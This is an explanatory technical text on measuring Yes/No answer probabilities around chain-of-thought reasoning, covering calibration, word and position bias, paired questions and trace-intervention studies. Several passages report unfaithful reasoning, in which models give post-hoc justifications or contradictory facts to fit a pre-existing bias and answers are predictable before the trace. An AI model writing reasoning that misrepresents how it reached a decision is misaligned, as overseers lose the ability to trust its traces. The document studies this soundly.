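Reasoning helps most when the answer takes several steps to work out. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built models that compute the probabilities of the option letters before reasoning and return those probabilities if the highest is at least 0.9. Otherwise, the model writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens and computes the probabilities again. For each option, it then returns 25% of the first probability plus 75% of the second.

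In one of their examples, a 27-billion-parameter model must decide whether a company's rules allow a data export. A rule sends any case under a legal hold to a human reviewer, with an exception for exports of fewer than 100 records, and this one has 8. Before reasoning, the model assigned a probability of 0.567 to "escalate" and 0.408 to "approve". It identified the exception in its 159-token trace, and the probability of "approve" rose to 0.995. The combined probability was 0.848, and the answer was right.

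The example comes from DecisionPivot, a benchmark of 7,800 generated problems whose answers a program can check. The model answered 39% of them directly, with 96% accuracy. On the others, accuracy rose from 57% before reasoning to 93% after the two readings were combined, with 1,783 errors corrected and 94 introduced. The same company made the models and the benchmark, though Zhuang and colleagues say they did not use DecisionPivot to choose any settings.

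On 2,986 held-out questions that were more ordinary, the gain was much smaller, from 77.0% to 79.2% when the same model reasoned about every question. The readings after reasoning were somewhat overconfident, most of all in the 4-billion-parameter model. Its calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 8.1 percentage points. Dividing the logits by a constant fitted on other data reduced this to 3.2 points without changing which answer each trace favoured.

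Zhuang and colleagues chose the 75% weight because it gave good Brier scores. The combined value is a forecast and does not measure the stated decision, which depends only on the reading after the trace. For the 9-billion-parameter model, that reading alone was also more accurate on DecisionPivot, with both problems in a matched pair correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the combination.

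Another of their results is a reason not to keep only the most confident trace. They used the 9-billion-parameter model to check answers written by other models. Of the individual answers it rated 80% to 90% likely to be right, 92% were right, compared with 78% of answers with the same rating that had scored highest out of 32 candidates. Picking the trace with the largest gap would probably introduce the same kind of error.

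### What changes when another model reads the trace

A trace can determine the answer without determining the size of the gap between answers. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models their own and each other's traces, then read the probabilities of the answer letters. The questions asked for judgments on which 100 people had disagreed, such as whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither.

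The trace almost completely determined the top answer. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 43.7% before reasoning. All seven models scored 67.2% when given its traces and 60.9% when given those of Olmo-3-32B-Think. Differences between traces accounted for about 99% of the variance in accuracy. But the model reading the trace accounted for 71% of the variance in how well the ranking of the three options matched the human ranking, and the trace for only 13%. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer, while the model's own tendencies determine the rest of the distribution.

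The result about ranking does not carry over to Yes and No, because with two options the ranking is the same as the answer. On the two-option questions tested, the trace accounted for 99% of the variance in both the ranking and the answer. A result about the size of the preference might carry over. On the same questions, the reading model accounted for 77% of the variance in how far the distribution was from the human one.

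However, Chen, Hu and colleagues divided each option's logit by the sum of the options' logits instead of using softmax. Their method turns logits of 30 and 20 into 0.60 and 0.40, whereas softmax gives 0.99995 and 0.00005. Adding 10 to both logits would change their figures to 0.57 and 0.43, even though the gap between the logits would still be 10. Part of the difference between models could therefore come from the general level of their logits. A check with softmax gave similar results, but it covered only one set of three-option questions and used a temperature of 10, which divides every gap by 10. For a Yes/No gap, the safe reading is that another model will usually reach the answer a trace argues for, but that the sizes of two models' gaps are not comparable without further evidence.

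### How these results fit together

Reasoning improved the choice of answer on DecisionPivot but worsened the ranking of shoppers, and the two tasks call for different kinds of probability. Whether the rules allow an export has a definite answer, so a probability of 0.995 is appropriate once a trace has found the exception. This is consistent with Duan and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped most with exact calculations.

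Whether a shopper will use a coupon stays uncertain however long the model reasons. Suppose one shopper has a 30% chance of using it and another has a 5% chance. No is the best answer for both, so reasoning to No in each case doesn't reduce accuracy. But if the log-probability gaps after reasoning are −6.1 and −6.3, their order may depend on the wording of the traces, and they no longer show the difference in likelihood that matters to the retailer. A reading taken before reasoning can reflect many weak clues at once, including ones the model would not mention in a four-sentence trace.

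The cross-trace result fits both cases. If the reasoning text determines the top answer, then good reasoning corrects errors, and a stock story about price-conscious shoppers leads to the same answer for very different shoppers.

A choice such as the one about the nuclear plant has neither a checkable answer nor a recorded outcome, so accuracy and calibration give no reason to prefer one reading over the other. The reading has to be chosen by what it is defined to measure. The gap after the trace measures the stated decision. The gap before reasoning measures what the model would say if it had to answer at once, and is worth recording separately. Even after saturation, the share of traces ending in Yes or No can still show uncertainty about the stated decision.

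### What to report

Suppose an experimenter samples 40 traces for the original nuclear-plant question and 40 for the version that mentions staff in the building. Nearly all gaps are beyond ±4, and the mean two-way probabilities are 0.79 and 0.62. The difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.37, so 40 traces per version are too few to establish an effect. With about 56 traces per version, a difference of this size would be two standard errors from zero.

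1. The number of questions, wordings and traces per wording, and the sampling settings.
2. The mean two-way probability for each question and condition, as the main result, with an interval based on the variation between traces.
3. The share of traces that favour Yes and the median size of the gap. If a log-scale figure for the overall answer is needed, it should be the log-odds of the mean probability, not the mean gap.
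4. The share of two-way probabilities below 0.02 or above 0.98, for each condition.
5. The pre-reasoning gap, read with the same template and cue.
6. For claims about a whole set of questions, an interval that treats each question as one case, along with the variance within and between questions.
7. Where outcomes or correct answers exist, accuracy, AUC and the Brier score for the readings before and after reasoning, next to the Brier score of a constant forecast.

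## Separating the decision from a bias toward one word

For the nuclear-plant question, the model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Suppose the gap after the trace is 2. This may be because the model favours rerouting the power. But the model may also be more likely to write "Yes" than "No" whatever the question, to choose the option listed first or last in the prompt, or to agree with whatever a question proposes. The gap combines all of these effects, so a gap of zero does not necessarily mean that the model is indifferent.

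*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave an early example in which GPT-3 labelled film reviews Positive or Negative. With one prompt, the model assigned Positive a high probability so often that a threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives. The best threshold for that prompt was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy. It corresponds to a gap of about 0.75 between the log-probabilities of Positive and Negative, whereas a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 0.

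### Asking the question both ways

Suppose someone asks a model about a job offer. The gap is +3 for "Should I accept?" and +1 for "Should I refuse?", so the model answers Yes to both. Let v be its lean toward accepting and b its pull toward "Yes". Yes means accepting in one question and refusing in the other, so v changes sign and b does not:

b + v = 3

b − v = 1

Half the difference between the gaps gives v = 1, and half their sum gives b = 2. The model leans toward accepting, with a corrected two-way probability of 0.73. Used alone, the question about accepting would have put that probability at 0.95, and the question about refusing at 0.27.

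*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) applies the same principle to pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. It adds log P(Yes) for the good sentence to log P(No) for the bad one, and counts the model as correct if this total exceeds the total for the two wrong answers. This is equivalent to checking whether log P(Yes) − log P(No) is larger for the good sentence. The model can therefore answer Yes to both sentences and still pass, because a constant bias toward one word changes both differences equally.

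If the bias toward one word is the same in two conditions, it cancels when they are compared, so correcting for it matters most for claims about the model's absolute preference, such as "the model favours accepting".

### When the questions are not opposites

The calculation assumes that a Yes to refusing means the same as a No to accepting. But the model may conclude in its reasoning that the person should negotiate, and then answer No to both questions, perhaps with a gap of −2 each time. Half the sum is then −2, which looks like a bias toward the word "No" even though the answers are consistent.

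*Coherence Under Commitment* tested four small models on 204 logic problems without letting them reason first. For each problem, it asked whether a conclusion follows from the premises and whether its negation follows, then added the two probabilities of YES. TinyLlama-1.1B's total averaged 1.698 and exceeded 1 on every problem, so the model tended to affirm both the conclusion and its negation. The average was still 1.645 when the answers were True and False, and 1.612 when they were Entailed and Refuted, which suggests a general bias toward affirming rather than a bias toward the word "YES".

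Qwen2.5-3B's total averaged only 0.115, which *Coherence Under Commitment* treats as abstention. In 62 of the problems, however, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, so No is the right answer to both, and perfect answers would average 0.70 rather than 1. Qwen2.5-3B's total is still far too low, but assuming that exactly one of the two always follows would overestimate its bias toward No. A plausible total also doesn't show that the answers are right. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.674 but classified only 40% of the problems correctly.

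A model often suggests a third option in its reasoning, so an experimenter can count the traces in which it recommends neither accepting nor refusing. If there are many, the experimenter can't use the answer to "Should I refuse?" to correct the answer to "Should I accept?" for a bias toward one word.

### When the pull differs between the questions

The estimate also assumes that b is the same for both questions, but "refuse" is a negative word and could make "No" more likely. Suppose the model has no lean, but its pull toward "Yes" is 3 with the word "accept" and 1 with "refuse". The gaps are again +3 and +1, and the estimated lean of 1 comes entirely from the wording.

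An experimenter can detect this problem by comparing results across several pairs of wordings, for example "take the offer" against "turn it down", but not from two gaps alone. If the estimated lean changes sign between pairs, the experimenter should not claim that the model favours either answer.

### Word, order and verdict in moral dilemmas

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these pulls in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas (18 in the main analysis) and 1.35 million calls. Huang counted sampled answers instead of reading log-probability gaps, but in a side test on two open-weight models, the frequency of sampled answers closely tracked the logits at the answer position.

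In each dilemma, one course of action sacrificed something or broke a rule for the greater good. The prompt asked either whether the model approved of that course or whether it opposed it, and ended with "yes or no" or "no or yes". Each dilemma had 12 matched pairs of wordings, in a balanced design of two verbs and two orders. For each order, Huang took the probability that the model endorsed the course when "yes" meant endorsing it, and subtracted the probability when "no" did. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the model favours "no" whatever the question.

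Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, and Huang's results imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, which here favors the option printed last.

Even this design can't separate a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward affirming. Huang therefore also used neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and created eight versions by varying the verb, the meaning of the labels and their order. Averaging over these versions isolates the tendency to answer in the affirmative whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose".

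| Model, reasoning off | Total, "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The Sonnet 4.5 figures call for some caution because Huang's parser could fully read only 43% of the model's matched sets of yes/no answers. Position effects had no common direction across models. In the yes/no questions, every sizable effect in a Claude model favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first.

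*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents both orders when it asks models which of two situations is morally worse, and calls this standard practice. For Sonnet 4.5, presenting both orders would remove the −0.21 and leave the −0.70. Neutral labels can also add their own bias. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.32 toward B, so experimenters who use labels have to swap them as well.

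Luna looks almost unbiased when it answers yes or no, but strongly inclined to agree when it answers with A/B labels. It may have a bias toward agreeing that is canceled in the yes/no format by a bias against the word "yes". Alternatively, the label format itself may change how the model answers.

A further test supports the second explanation. Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the complementary action, instead of only swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict dropped from 0.42 to 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its word pull went from −0.03 to −0.29. The measured bias therefore depends on how the question is reversed, so a study should use more than one kind of reversal.

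The balanced answers nevertheless ranked the dilemmas much as other methods did. Huang also had models rate each course of action on numerical scales and state a decision in their own words, which a separate model then classified. The free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 both with the ratings and with the balanced binary answers. Because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation, this supports the ranking of the dilemmas more than it supports where the point of indifference lies.

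### What extended reasoning changes

When the models reasoned at length, the largest biases shrank. Total bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but Huang detected no change in its word effect. Luna's total bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while its bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22.

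A reasoning setting does not guarantee a trace. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, so researchers need to check that the traces exist.

The answers can show less bias even when the pull on the gap is just as large. Suppose v is 8 and b is 2. The gaps for the two job-offer questions are then +10 and −6, and the model chooses to accept the offer more than 99.7% of the time under either wording. Counting answers would show almost no bias, though the pull is the same size as before.

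We can check this with Huang's fitted model. It sets the log-odds of endorsing a course to (θ + m)/s when the wording favours that course and (θ − m)/s when it does not. θ is the language model's stance from the numerical ratings, m is the effect of the wording in the same units, and s is larger when the language model's answers change more gradually with its stance. In the notation of the job-offer example, v is θ/s and b is m/s.

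For Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m by 59%, but the pull toward "no" on the log scale, m/s, barely changed, going from −1.11 to −1.21. The drop in m came from s, which fell enough for the same stance to count about 2.7 times as much. This comes from separate fits for one model, but it suggests that reasoning can make a word bias harder to see by strengthening the model's lean, without removing the bias. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases, but its answers were so decisive that Huang could not establish whether the underlying pull was small too.

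### One trace or two

To apply the paired correction after reasoning, the experimenter also needs a trace for "Should I refuse?". Reusing the trace from "Should I accept?" keeps the reasoning constant, but if it ends with "So the answer is yes", that sentence now follows a question about refusing. A model that copies the last line will answer Yes even though the reasoning supports accepting, which would look like a bias toward "Yes". Cutting the last line helps only partly, because the rest of the trace still addresses whether to accept.

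Generating a new trace avoids this mismatch because each gap then measures the stated decision for its own question. But the two readings then differ in reasoning as well as wording, so one trace per question is not enough.

As a compromise, the experimenter can ask "Accept or refuse?", have the model reason without ending in Yes or No, and then append either "Should I accept? Answer:" or "Should I refuse? Answer:" to the same reasoning trace.

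| Design | Pull it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New traces for each question | Pull in the reasoning and at the answer position combined | Needs many traces |
| First trace reused | Pull at the answer position, mixed with copying | The trace answers another question |
| One trace from a neutral question | Pull at the answer position | Misses any pull in the reasoning |

New traces should be the default, because a bias toward Yes or No can shape the reasoning itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The models reasoned about each question separately, ten times each, and another model classified the answers.

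Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was farther south, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat was farther south, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, its reasoning was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. In other pairs, models gave inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film.

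The log-probability gap between Yes and No after either reasoning trace would probably favour No strongly, and no adjustment at the answer position could restore the abandoned argument. The paired correction still recovers the right answer here. If the remaining runs all answered Yes, the log-odds of Yes across runs are −4.6 for the river and −0.5 for the salt flat. Half the difference is a preference of 2.0 for the salt flat being farther south, and half the sum is a bias of 2.6 toward "No".

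Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a wider bias in similar questions. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These are older models, and the rates leave out milder biases.

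Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that rewording a question may lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. However, they found that the models' internal activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation. Under either explanation, the paired questions get contradictory answers, and a design that reuses one reasoning trace would not reveal why.

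### Subtracting a baseline

Another approach is to measure the bias with an input that has no content. Zhao and colleagues replaced the film review with "N/A", and GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input, which subtracts 0.48 from the gap between the two log-probabilities. In their experiments, they averaged the results for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

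An empty input can introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence follows from a question. With "N/A" in place of both, the model favours Yes because the texts match.

This method was designed for models that answer immediately, and reasoning makes it even harder to use. If the question is "N/A", the model will probably write a trace about the missing question, and the gap between the Yes and No log-probabilities will reflect that reasoning. If the model writes no trace, the baseline measures its bias toward one word before reasoning, which may differ from its bias afterwards.

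*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) estimates the bias from real questions instead. It averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 questions, half with the correct answer Yes and half No, then subtracts each average from that answer's log-probability in later readings. The 12 open-weight models tested, which answered without a reasoning trace, had a moderate overall bias toward "No". On one reading-comprehension set, the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for the content-free method. For the version trained to follow instructions, the gain was only 2.1 points, slightly less than with the content-free method.

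The corrections rarely transferred. Bhatt and Ivanova called a transfer successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Only 10% of corrections met this standard when applied to another model or prompt format, and 22% when applied to another set of questions. A bias estimated on arithmetic questions should therefore not be subtracted from gaps for moral choices.

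The nuclear-plant question has no correct answer, so correct answers can't be used to balance a calibration set. Averaging over unbalanced questions would remove any real tendency to favour one side along with the word bias. Reversed pairs avoid this because each question is matched with its opposite, and the average gap over a pair is the estimate of b.

### Applying the correction to the plant question

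For the nuclear-plant question, an experimenter could ask whether the agent should reroute power through its own systems and whether it should keep its own systems out of the repair. Each question would have two versions, one with "Yes" printed first and one with "No" printed first. Suppose 20 new traces for each of the four versions give the mean two-way probabilities below.

| Question | Order in the prompt | Probability of Yes | Probability of favouring rerouting |
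|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute? | Yes first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reroute? | No first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Keep out? | Yes first | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Keep out? | No first | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The model's average probability of favouring rerouting is 0.725, whereas the original prompt alone would have given 0.90. The difference between the two questions is 0.35 with "Yes" first and 0.15 with "No" first. The average of these differences, 0.25, is the pull toward "Yes", which may include a tendency to agree. Half the gap between them, 0.10, is the pull toward the option printed first. If nearly every trace ends close to certainty, the standard error of the 0.725 is about 0.05, so the model clearly leans toward rerouting with these wordings.

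Averaging probabilities gives a different result from correcting the gaps. In the job-offer example, the probability of accepting is 0.95 under one question and 0.27 under the other. Their average, 0.61, is how often the model would favour accepting if each wording appeared half the time. Correcting the gaps gives 0.73, which is an estimate of the probability of accepting with the pull toward one word removed. Both results are above 0.5 only if the model leans toward accepting. After saturation, the average probability is the safer choice, as it is when combining traces.

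## What the gap shows about how the decision was reached

Suppose a model writes 300 words about the safety of the staff at the nuclear plant, closes the trace, and gives a gap of 9.5. The gap does not show that concern for the staff led the model to choose the repair. It could be just as large if the model had favoured Yes as soon as it read the question and then written a justification, or if it had copied "yes" from its last sentence. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the trace, or the activations behind it, and measure how the answer changes. Most experiments of this kind use exam questions or moves in a game, so they are indirect evidence about a Yes/No decision.

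### Cutting the trace short

The simplest change is to stop the reasoning earlier. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning trace after each sentence, appended a cue that began "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and the probability of its most likely next token. A 40-sentence trace gives 41 forced answers, including one with no reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

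In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on one set of mathematics problems, the probability mostly stayed near its starting level and then jumped close to its final level. The largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked their answers, but this had little effect on the forced answer.

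To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers instead, these rates fell to 27% and 72%. The text before the boundary matters more, but the later text matters too, since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

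For these results, Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This selection makes sense for studying where reasoning has its effect, but the results can't be used to estimate how often reasoning has no effect. Every remaining trace raises the probability by at least 0.5, so the finding is only that one sentence usually accounts for most of the rise.

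Part of the sharpness may also come from the probability scale. Suppose each of three sentences raises the Yes/No gap by 3, taking it from −4.5 to 4.5. The two-way probability of Yes then goes from 0.01 to 0.18, 0.82 and 0.99, so the middle sentence raises it about 3.7 times as much as either of the others. An experimenter looking for the moment of decision should plot the gap as well as the probability.

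*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual change in a setting closer to a decision. GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a small text maze, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in each trace, Okcu and colleagues forced a choice and applied softmax to the logits of UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT, much as *Reasoning Theater* did with answer letters. They defined the settling point as the earliest point after which the most probable move no longer changed.

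Across 1,276 decisions, the median settling point was 49% of the way through the trace. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, which a single jump in each trace can't explain. The rise in average probability couldn't rule out single jumps, because an average can rise smoothly even if every trace jumps, as long as the jumps come at different places. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one more switch.

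The two studies also measured different events. The commitment boundary is the largest rise in probability, and the settling point is the last change of answer. The first can come early in a trace and the second late, so anyone who reports when a model "decided" should state which one they measured.

Okcu and colleagues also compared when the forced choice settled with when the model announced its move in the text. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence announcing the move, with no different move mentioned afterwards. The forced choice had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The probability of the eventual move also rose almost as much when they counted only readings taken before the trace had proposed any move, so the forced choice was not just repeating a move the model had already written.

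### What a forced answer leaves open

An experimenter can force an answer at any point, whether or not the model has reached one. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) used two different cues to get answers from the same stored partial traces. The cues produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither cue was much more accurate than the other, so many of the early answers seem to depend on how the experimenter asked for them.

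A model can also abandon an answer it has repeated. In one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong forced answer, 37, at ten consecutive readings 64 tokens apart before reaching the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues collected 1,500 traces from this model and looked for the first point where three consecutive forced answers agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed traces. In 736 of the traces, the model gave a stable forced answer that it later abandoned.

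This problem is harder to detect with Yes and No. Two unrelated answers to a mathematics problem rarely match, but two unrelated Yes/No answers agree half the time if both words are equally likely. A bias toward one word makes agreement even more common. If a model tends to write "No" whenever it has to answer early, both cues will produce "No" from the first sentence on, and the model will appear to have decided immediately in any trace that ends in "No". The experimenter can check for such a bias by also taking early readings for the reversed question.

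A forced answer also differs from a forecast of the model's final answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the probability that the model would be right if stopped now from the probability that it will be right if it continues. The same distinction applies to questions with no correct answer. A gap of −1 halfway through a trace means the model would probably say No if stopped there. But if 16 of 20 continuations from that point end in Yes, the best forecast of its final answer is Yes.

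An early forced answer also doesn't show that the rest of the argument is bad or insincere. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write less after their answer is available, distinguishes when the answer becomes available from whether the written premises imply it and whether the visible steps caused the computation that produced it. For example, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how much text follows its result. The paper's method dates a model's commitment by when a forced answer is correct, so it can't be applied to the nuclear-plant question, which has no correct answer.

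### Giving the model another trace

A trace that has been cut short still matches its question, so a stronger test is to pair a question with reasoning written for a different one. Okcu and colleagues paired the maze position from one decision with part of a trace from another, in which the model had made a different move. They used 396 such pairs, with the traces cut at about 10%, 50% or 90% of their length, and 396 controls in which the position and the trace favoured the same move.

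At all three cuts, the move that matched the transplanted trace had an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, while the move that matched the position in the prompt had between 0.13 and 0.17. At the latest cut, the model's most probable move matched the trace in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs and 98.5% of the controls. So the text of the trace strongly affects the forced choice, but a conflicting prompt also has some effect. An explicit instruction to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in only 5.8% of cases.

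It is less clear which part of the text had this effect. Much of the early reasoning describes the maze, such as where the agent and the walls are. A transplanted description may lead the model to choose a sensible move for the wrong position, even if it includes no reason to prefer one move over another. The result at the 10% cut is also surprisingly strong, given that the probability of the eventual move averaged only 0.35 over the first tenth of the original traces, so the transplanted pairs may not be typical of all the decisions.

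A single sentence can have a similar effect without giving a reason. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence at 240 points in the traces. It reads as if the model has rechecked the maze and confirmed that its second-choice move is correct. The table covers the 201 cases where that move was not the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Share of cases that switched to the suggested move |
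|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the suggestion mattered. The table also shows that a high probability only partly protects a choice from being overturned. A bare assertion overturned most choices with a gap of at least 2.9, which for Yes and No corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

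In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of a trace matters, or only its length and style. They gave five models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, inserted traces before a forced answer, and read the next-token probabilities of the option letters. The table gives the range of results across models and question sets for full-length inserts.

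| Text inserted before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for another question, of the same length | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens, of the same length | −3.9 to +4.2 |

The gain therefore depends mostly on the text being about the question at hand and in a coherent order. This does not show that the model uses the steps as a reader would, because the answer also tends to appear near the end of a coherent trace. Ballon and colleagues limit their claim to how the text affects the answer, and leave open whether the text reflects the model's internal process.

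They also gave stronger models the partial traces of weaker ones, on questions where the weaker model's forced answer was wrong. On the science questions, with 80% of the trace inserted, the stronger model repeated the wrong answer in 50.2% to 66.1% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 30.1% to 56.8% when it could continue reasoning first. Some of this repetition may come from options that mislead both models even without a trace. But the difference shows that an immediate answer follows borrowed text more closely than an answer the model gives after further reasoning of its own. This is a reason to treat a gap after another model's trace as a measure of that text's effect rather than as the reading model's own stated decision.

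### When the model copies its conclusion

A trace determines the answer most strongly when the model copies the answer from it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three small models on school arithmetic problems, where the trace usually ends with the result. Liu took traces from problems the models had solved, changed selected numbers, added the marker that normally precedes the answer, and had the model fill in the answer. The table shows how often that answer was still right.

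| Trace before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, right result | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong result | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, result cut off | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No trace | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

When a trace included a result, accuracy depended mainly on whether that result was right and very little on whether the steps were. Removing a wrong result while keeping the right steps raised Qwen's accuracy from 7.6% to 39.9%, so Qwen could sometimes finish the calculation itself but rarely did so when there was a number to copy. Gemma handled inserted traces poorly in general, and got only 60.4% right even with an unchanged one.

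The wording around the number mattered as much as its position. When Liu appended a wrong number in the phrase "the answer is", Qwen copied it 89.3% of the time and Llama 87.7%, compared with 44.8% and 26.0% when the number stood alone. Larger models copied less often, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a new wrong number at most about 30% of the time. The results therefore do not establish that a current reasoning model copies in this way, but they give a reason to test for it.

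For a Yes/No gap, the corresponding test is to reverse the last sentence of the trace. Suppose a trace about the plant ends with "So the answer is yes" and has a gap of 9.5. The gap falls to 3.1 when the experimenter removes that sentence, and to −4.0 when they replace it with "So the answer is no". If the effects of the sentence and the rest of the trace add up, the sentence contributes half the difference between 9.5 and −4.0, which is 6.75, and the rest contributes half their sum, which is 2.75. The gap without the sentence, 3.1, is close to 2.75, so the additive estimate is reasonable here, and about 70% of the original gap comes from the sentence stating the answer. If the gap had stayed at 8 after the reversal, it would depend much more on the argument than on the last sentence.

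The end of a trace can also distort the reading even when it doesn't name a wrong answer. In 27% of the traces in Ballon and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B wrote a formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. The command pushed the reading toward option A, so accuracy was lower after the full trace than after 90% of it. A sudden change in the gap over the last few sentences is a reason to check the text before concluding that the model changed its mind.

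### A lean that exists before the trace

The experiments so far show that the text affects the answer, and others show that one can often predict the answer before the model has written any text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five older models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They labelled the answers A and B in random order.

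For each model, they recorded the activations (the numbers the network computes at each layer) at the last token before the reasoning. They split 500 training questions by whether the model went on to answer yes or no, averaged the activations in each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in that direction. The table gives the AUC of this score as a predictor of yes answers, where 0.5 is chance.

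| Task | AUC before the trace, five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

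The model usually answers correctly, so activations that reflected only the correct answer would still predict most of its decisions. On anachronisms, however, the smallest Qwen model got only 67.2% of the questions right after reasoning. A score that perfectly tracked the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.67 there. The actual AUC was 0.988, so the direction must also predict most of the model's mistakes.

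Answers to logic questions were the hardest to predict in advance, and reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most on those questions. This makes sense if the model has to work out those answers while it writes. Moral or practical choices may be more like the questions about social behaviour, whose answers were almost fully predictable, but Cox and colleagues did not test dilemmas like the nuclear-plant one.

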